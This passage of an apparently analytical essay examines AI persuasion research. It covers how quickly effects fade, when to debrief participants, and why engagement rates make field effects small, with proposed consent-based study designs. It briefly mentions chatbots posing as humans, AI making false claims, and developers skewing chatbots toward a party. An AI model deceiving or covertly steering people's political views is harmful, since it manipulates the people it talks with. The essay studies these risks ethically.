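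A fading effect can still matter if people act on it in time. The money participants gave in the first session went to the charity whatever they thought four months later, and a signature stays on a petition. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs an effect that lasts one day. In such cases, the immediate effect is the right one to report. A long follow-up is more useful for judging whether AI systems could gradually shift public opinion. Any gradual shift also depends on how often people talk with these systems, and the researchers suggest testing whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

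The follow-up also gives some evidence about demand effects, because people are unlikely to remember after ten months what a researcher wanted to hear. The remaining 1.9 points are therefore probably a real change of opinion. Some of the 11 points that disappeared could have been demand effects rather than persuasion, but the follow-up cannot show how many.

### Why most of the loss probably comes early

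The simplest model of fading is that an effect loses the same proportion every month, as a radioactive material does. The effect after t months is then

E(t) = E(0) × 2^(-t ÷ h)

where h is the half-life, the time in which half the effect disappears. Taking 12.9 points at the start and 1.9 after ten months gives

h = 10 × ln 2 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9)

or about 3.6 months. With that half-life, 83% of the effect should remain after one month. The one-month follow-ups found only a third to a half, so a constant rate does not fit both results. Starting from the other end does not work either. An effect that kept only 40% of its size every month would be about a thousandth of a point after ten months.

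Both results fit if the effect falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If 60% of it disappears in the first month, the remaining 5.2 points fall to 1.9 over the next nine months, a half-life of about 6.2 months.

| Time since the conversation | Constant rate | Fast first month, then slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 month | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| 2 months | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 months | 5.0 | 3.3 |
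| 10 months | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The 3.6-month half-life is only a rough estimate. The interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points at the follow-up is consistent with a half-life of 2.0 to 5.1 months, which would leave 71% to 87% of the effect after one month. Some participants returned after five months rather than ten. If everyone had returned after five, the half-life would be 1.8 months and 68% of the effect would remain after one month. These one-month figures are all well above the 36% to 42% in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

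This argument is weaker because it combines results from different studies. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, which used a range of persuasion strategies on hundreds of issues. The later figures come mostly from newer models that all followed one strategy, on ten issues. Perhaps the newer models' effects last longer, in which case the effects could have faded more steadily than the second column of effects suggests. Only a study that follows up with the same people several times can settle this, and the Institute and Oxford team followed up only once.

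Studies with shorter follow-ups give mixed evidence that effects fade early. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that explained how Republicans think about environmental policy, or with one that discussed cats and dogs. A week later, 924 of 1,104 people returned, at similar rates in both groups, and the first group felt only about 0.15 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans. The researchers call this a faint trace and note that other short attempts to reduce partisan hostility had lost much of their effect within two weeks.

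Two other studies detected no fading after two weeks, but neither rules it out. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) relies on only 47 people who returned for the follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) had 400 participants and estimated the same effect, 0.187 points on its scale, on the day of the dialogue and 14 days later. The interval around the change between those two estimates runs from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by almost half without the study detecting it.

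If the loss comes early, one month is a good date for the first follow-up, because the two columns in the table differ most there. It also takes far fewer people than waiting. If the standard deviation is 27 points and the correlation between the first and last answers is 0.6, detecting an effect of 5.2 points takes about 270 returning people per group, and detecting 1.9 points takes about 2,030. The correlation is lower than the 0.8 used for a single session because opinions drift over time. If 69% return, the team has to start with about 390 people per group to detect the larger effect and 2,940 to detect the smaller one.

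### Debriefing at once or measuring later

Measuring persuasion late conflicts with debriefing participants early. If researchers correct the AI's false claims at the end of the first session, the follow-up measures only the persuasion that remains after a correction. Targets of a real influence campaign get no correction, so the result may understate how long covert persuasion lasts. If researchers delay the correction until the follow-up, some participants may believe something false for months and could vote differently or refuse a vaccine because of it.

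*The Levers of Political Persuasion* debriefed people at the end of the first session, a month before the follow-up, while Costello and colleagues waited until their experiments were over. The timing may explain a little of the difference between their results, although the topics of the conversations probably explain more.

Researchers should decide when to correct false claims based on what the AI says and how much harm a false belief could do. If the topic is health or an approaching election, they should correct false claims in the first session, even though this makes the follow-up less realistic. They can reduce the need for corrections by using an AI that makes only claims they have checked, but the debriefing still has to tell participants what the AI left out.

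On a low-stakes subject, such as school uniforms, researchers can reasonably delay the full explanation until after the last survey if the consent form says they will. This fits the psychologists' ethics code because participation ends with that survey. A one-month delay is easier to defend than a ten-month delay, and it covers the period in which most of the effect probably disappears.

People who don't return for the follow-up survey also need the debriefing. If a team put it on the last page of a survey to which 69% of people replied, almost a third would never see it. The team should send the debriefing to every participant on a fixed date, and straight away to anyone who withdraws.

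Researchers can also measure how much the timing of the debriefing matters. They debrief a randomly chosen half of the persuaded participants in the first session and the other half after the follow-up, then compare their opinions at the follow-up. With the same standard deviation and correlation, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,830 returning people in each half. Other teams working on similar subjects could then debrief everyone immediately and use the measured difference to estimate how long the effect would have lasted without a debriefing.

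## Checking study results against the outside world

A follow-up measures how long an effect lasts among people who took part in a study. Those people agreed to give a chatbot their attention, usually for pay, unlike most people a campaign or influence operation tries to reach. In autumn 2026 several writers argued that AI persuasion mostly fails because most of its targets haven't agreed to give it their attention. If they are right, studies with consent do distort the picture, as covert testers claim, but by making AI look more dangerous than it is.

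### The sceptics' arguments

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots change opinions in experiments. He calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to shift an opinion they already have.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) ranks today's systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. This is lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch's definition of persuasion goes well beyond argument to include things like building relationships and capturing attention. Linch also gives more weight to an overall impression that AI has had little influence in the world than to the experiments, a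 judgement others can't easily check.

Yet Linch thinks that being unethical made the Zurich experiment more ecologically valid, since malicious persuaders will lie too. The article also treats the gap between GPT-4o's score of about 78 in OpenAI's archival test and its 98th percentile result in Zurich as a sign that ordinary tests fail to bring out all that a model can do. But the two figures measure different things, so some of the gap would exist even if the replies were equally good. Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, a score of 78 means that the average AI reply beats about 86% of human ones, while the Zurich percentile is the rank of a whole arm's delta rate.

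Tadepalli (2026) goes furthest in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluding that persuasion study results do not carry over to real life. He points out that participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

Part of Tadepalli's evidence comes from the US midterm elections of November 2026, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. He reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

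These results are weak evidence about chatbots. AI-generated advertisements make video cheaper to produce, but viewers don't converse with them. Polls also record the new opinions of people who changed their minds before being surveyed, so persuasion need not cause a polling error. And if AI conversations moved the electorate by a few tenths of a point, a four-point error from other causes would hide the effect. The results make a large effect less likely, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

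### Being moved and paying attention

A covert test might show whether people who engage with an AI persuader change their minds, and whether people engage at all when nobody has paid them to. Its defenders usually treat these two questions as one.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI moved people by 12.9 points in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Suppose a campaign contacts 10,000 people, and 1% of them hold such a conversation. If those 100 people move as far as the paid participants did and nobody else moves, the average change among everyone contacted is

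0.01 × 12.9 = 0.129

or about 0.13 points. The study can be entirely right about the 100 and still give a poor idea of what the campaign achieves.

Even 0.13 may be too high, because people who answer an advertisement differ from people who sign up for studies. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared transcripts from both groups and found the paid study panel more persuadable or more willing to engage.

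The posters in the Zurich experiment had asked for arguments, but the experiment did not record whether they read the AI's replies. A missing delta could therefore mean that the argument was unconvincing or that the poster never read it.

Measuring an engaged person's response doesn't seem to require hiding the AI, either. In an experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues with about 5,200 people, one chatbot introduced itself as an AI and another posed as a teacher in Texas. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. On average, they raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. The difference between them was 0.00, with an interval of about 0.065 either way, so posing as a person added at most about a fifth to the effect.

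### Why reach matters more

Ben Tappin, who worked on the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers focus on how persuasive messages are when the number of people who see them matters more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A message that moves 100,000 readers by 1 point each has about 33 times the total effect of one that moves 1,000 readers by 3 points each.

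The AI's persuasive effect was 1.6 times that of elite debaters and 2.7 times that of ordinary crowdworkers. But nearly everyone on a paid panel talks with their assigned chatbot, while in open outreach between four and 17 people in every 1,000 do.

### Counting replies to openly labelled AI

Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured engagement by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms. Their first advertisement invited people to talk with it, and the second offered $1 for doing so. Even with this offer, 59% of people who opened the chat wrote nothing.

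Political campaigns now supply similar figures. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, which used chatbots to text voters and says it disclosed this at the start of each conversation. Vector Political, a firm that trains such chatbots, gave CBS totals for all its clients. It had given totals to public radio a little earlier, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The last column of the table assumes that everyone who engaged moved by 12.9 points.

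| Outreach | Contacted | Engaged | Share | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta advertisement | 14,523 accounts | 55 wrote at least one message | 0.4% | 0.05 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 users | 73 wrote at least two messages | 0.9% | 0.11 |
| Parsi campaign | 23,000 texts | about 400 people | 1.7% | 0.22 |
| Vector, total given to KERA News | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.10 to 0.15 |
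| Vector, total given to CBS News | over 3 million texts | over 35,000 conversations | about 1.2% | 0.15 |

These averages are too high because they count someone who types one sentence and leaves as having had a 14-minute conversation. This could be offset if a campaign texts the same person several times, because the share of people who engage is then higher than the share of texts that lead to a conversation.

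Repeated texts may also explain why Vector's figures differ. Its partner Marty Santalucia told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond, but his totals imply about 1%. Both can be true if each person received five or more texts, or if "respond" includes people who only asked the firm to stop. He also said that 10% to 20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts, and CBS News reports his claim that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. An hour between the first and last text doesn't mean an hour of attention, particularly as the chatbot often delays its answers while a second bot checks them. Tadepalli attributes the hour-long conversations to the same campaign as the 1.7% figure, but Vector's claim was about its work in general.

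Vendors' case studies need more caution than their response rates. Vendors choose which campaigns to describe, profit from good results, and rarely have a control group. Convos, another firm in this business, has its system score each voter's support for the candidate from 0 to 100. A high average score after the conversations might mean that the chatbot persuaded people, or that mostly supporters replied. Case studies are reasonable evidence that campaigns use the technology, but showing that it won votes requires a randomised comparison with voters who got no texts.

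### Would people reply more to a hidden AI?

A covert tester could object that all these rates come from people who knew, or soon learned, that they were dealing with a machine. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* reports that an Ohio candidate tried AI phone calls during the 2024 campaign, and nearly all of almost 1,000 voters hung up within seconds after a voice introduced itself as an AI volunteer. Three companies told the article's reporters that campaigns would buy their tools only if the public never found out. But people hang up on ordinary automated calls too, and nobody ran the same calls with human volunteers.

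Researchers can estimate how posing as a human volunteer would change an AI's reply rate without deceiving anyone. They send half the invitations from an AI system that identifies itself and half from a human volunteer, with the same wording otherwise, and anyone who replies talks with the party named in the invitation. The volunteer's reply rate is a good estimate of what an AI posing as a volunteer would get, because recipients would see the same message in both cases. Distinguishing a reply rate of 1.7% from one of 2.5% takes about 5,000 texts per group. The comparison covers only the decision to reply. An AI that hides what it is might also keep people talking longer, and researchers can test that in a partially blinded study with people who have agreed to take part in one.

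According to a Republican strategist quoted by KERA News, a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when the voter answers. Campaigns that disclose the AI only when it takes over could count how many voters leave the conversation after learning about it.

### Records that already exist

Users of X can summon its chatbot Grok into a public argument, and researchers can study the resulting posts without adding any of their own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites three such studies, including one of political discussion on X during Portugal's 2025 elections. Someone who summons Grok has already chosen to engage with it, so the reactions of others in the thread are more informative. A researcher can count how often they answer Grok, ignore it or leave. Estimating a share of around 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about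 9,500 threads. These records show what people posted but not whether their beliefs changed. Researchers' obligations to people whose archived posts are studied apply here too.

Developers' misuse reports provide evidence about people who hide their use of AI. Tadepalli summarises OpenAI's first report on influence operations, which covered five. None scored above 2 on the six-level Breakout Scale, meaning none gained traction with real audiences. He adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

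The 2024 report is good evidence that those five operations failed to win attention. It is weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because developers can report only the ones they catch, and the operations that hide best may also be the most competent. Operations have also changed their methods since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* says that campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations, citing a September 2026 report by Anthropic among other sources. Nobody can use the number of accounts a developer bans to estimate how many people these conversations persuade.

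Tadepalli's last example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts, discovered by the Midas Project, that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind, but offers no data. Counting the replies and reposts from outside the network would at least show whether the posts reached anyone.

### How survey effects have compared with field effects

Political scientists were asking whether study results hold in the outside world long before chatbots, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite three relevant papers. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green (2015) reviewed experiments run in parallel in the laboratory and the field and found that the results fell in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73), though they warned that selective publication may have inflated the correlation. Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit (2010) compared survey experiments on Medicare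 and Social Security with real government announcements on the same topics. Information changed attitudes in the surveys, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had come across them in the news, and that effect was smaller. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had almost no average effect on how people voted in general elections.

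A survey experiment is therefore a better guide to which message works best than to how large any message's effect will be. This fits the earlier point that comparisons between persuaders are more reliable than absolute effect sizes. None of these studies tested an AI system.

For their own cost estimates, Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's 16-point effect in a survey would remain a day after people saw it as an online advertisement. The median answer was 14%, or about 2.2 points, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Viewers could not skip the advertisement in the question, so the reduction reflects poorer attention, a less artificial setting and a day of forgetting, but not failure to reach people. These are guesses, however, and research the team cites found that campaign professionals are poor at predicting which messages persuade.

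The choice among those guesses can reverse a conclusion. Simon cites the team's estimate that AI persuasion costs roughly $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. To get the $100, the researchers used the lowest of the 12 guesses, 1%. A video that raised support by 5 points a month later in the survey would raise it by 0.05 points outside, and at 5 cents a view that is $100 per person persuaded. With the median guess of 14%, the effect is 0.7 points and the cost falls to about $7, which would make video advertisements seven to ten times cheaper than AI. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect at all, so the claim that AI is cheaper also depends on treating the two methods differently, a limitation they acknowledge.

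Anyone comparing a field result with a survey result also has to allow for exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of politicians who blame their opponents, uses a formula from DellaVigna and Gentzkow for the persuasion rate, the share of people reached who act because of a message when they otherwise would not have:

f = (y₁ - y₂) ÷ [r × (e₁ - e₂)] × 1 ÷ (1 - y₀)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the shares who act in the treated and untreated groups, e₁ and e₂ are the shares who could have been exposed, r is the fraction of those whom the message actually reached, and y₀ is the share who would have acted anyway. Suppose that 50.13% of the people a chatbot contacted support a proposal, compared with 50% of the people it did not contact, and that 1% of those contacted had a conversation with it. The rate is 0.0013 ÷ 0.01 × 1 ÷ 0.5, or 26%. A difference of only 0.13 percentage points across the whole group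 would then mean that about a quarter of the undecided or opposed people who talked with the chatbot came to support the proposal.

A researcher who doesn't know how many people a message reached cannot tell a weak message from a strong one that few people saw. In *Blameocracy*, the persuasion rate for donations is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have, and 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. Tadepalli's argument from election results also lacks a figure for reach.

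### People who come to the chatbot

The sceptics' argument is strongest where a persuader has to interrupt people to reach them. It applies much less to people who already talk with chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A developer that made its chatbot favour one party would not have to compete for their attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots posed no greater threat than existing campaign methods, but said this could change as more people use them.

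In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues predict that most people will keep seeing little political news and that public opinion will remain hard to change durably. They see the greater danger in states that build their preferred narratives into AI systems, and in actors with few resources who can now produce and monitor content cheaply. These are all predictions. Researchers could test the one about states with people who agree to let their own chatbot lean in a stated or randomly chosen direction for some weeks, and who can find out afterwards which direction it was.

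### A field test that tells people what it is

A field experiment on outreach that contacts one random group, leaves another alone and surveys both would need too many people to be practical. Detecting an average change of 0.13 points takes about 676,000 people per group at a standard deviation of 27, or about 243,000 if everyone also answers the question beforehand and the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8. Running the experiment covertly would not reduce these numbers.

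It takes far fewer people to randomise only those who reply:

1. An organisation sends a text inviting people to discuss an issue with an AI system, and the text names the university that is studying the conversations.
2. Anyone who answers reads a short consent form and gives an opinion.
3. Software assigns each person who agrees to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one.
4. Everyone gives an opinion again straight away and, if they have agreed to it, a month later.

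The share of texts that lead to a conversation measures engagement, and the difference between the two conversations measures persuasion. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 457 people in each group. If 1.7% of texts get a reply and half of the people who reply agree to take part, the organisation has to send about 108,000 texts, a small fraction of what Vector says it has sent. The analysis should include people who leave after one message.
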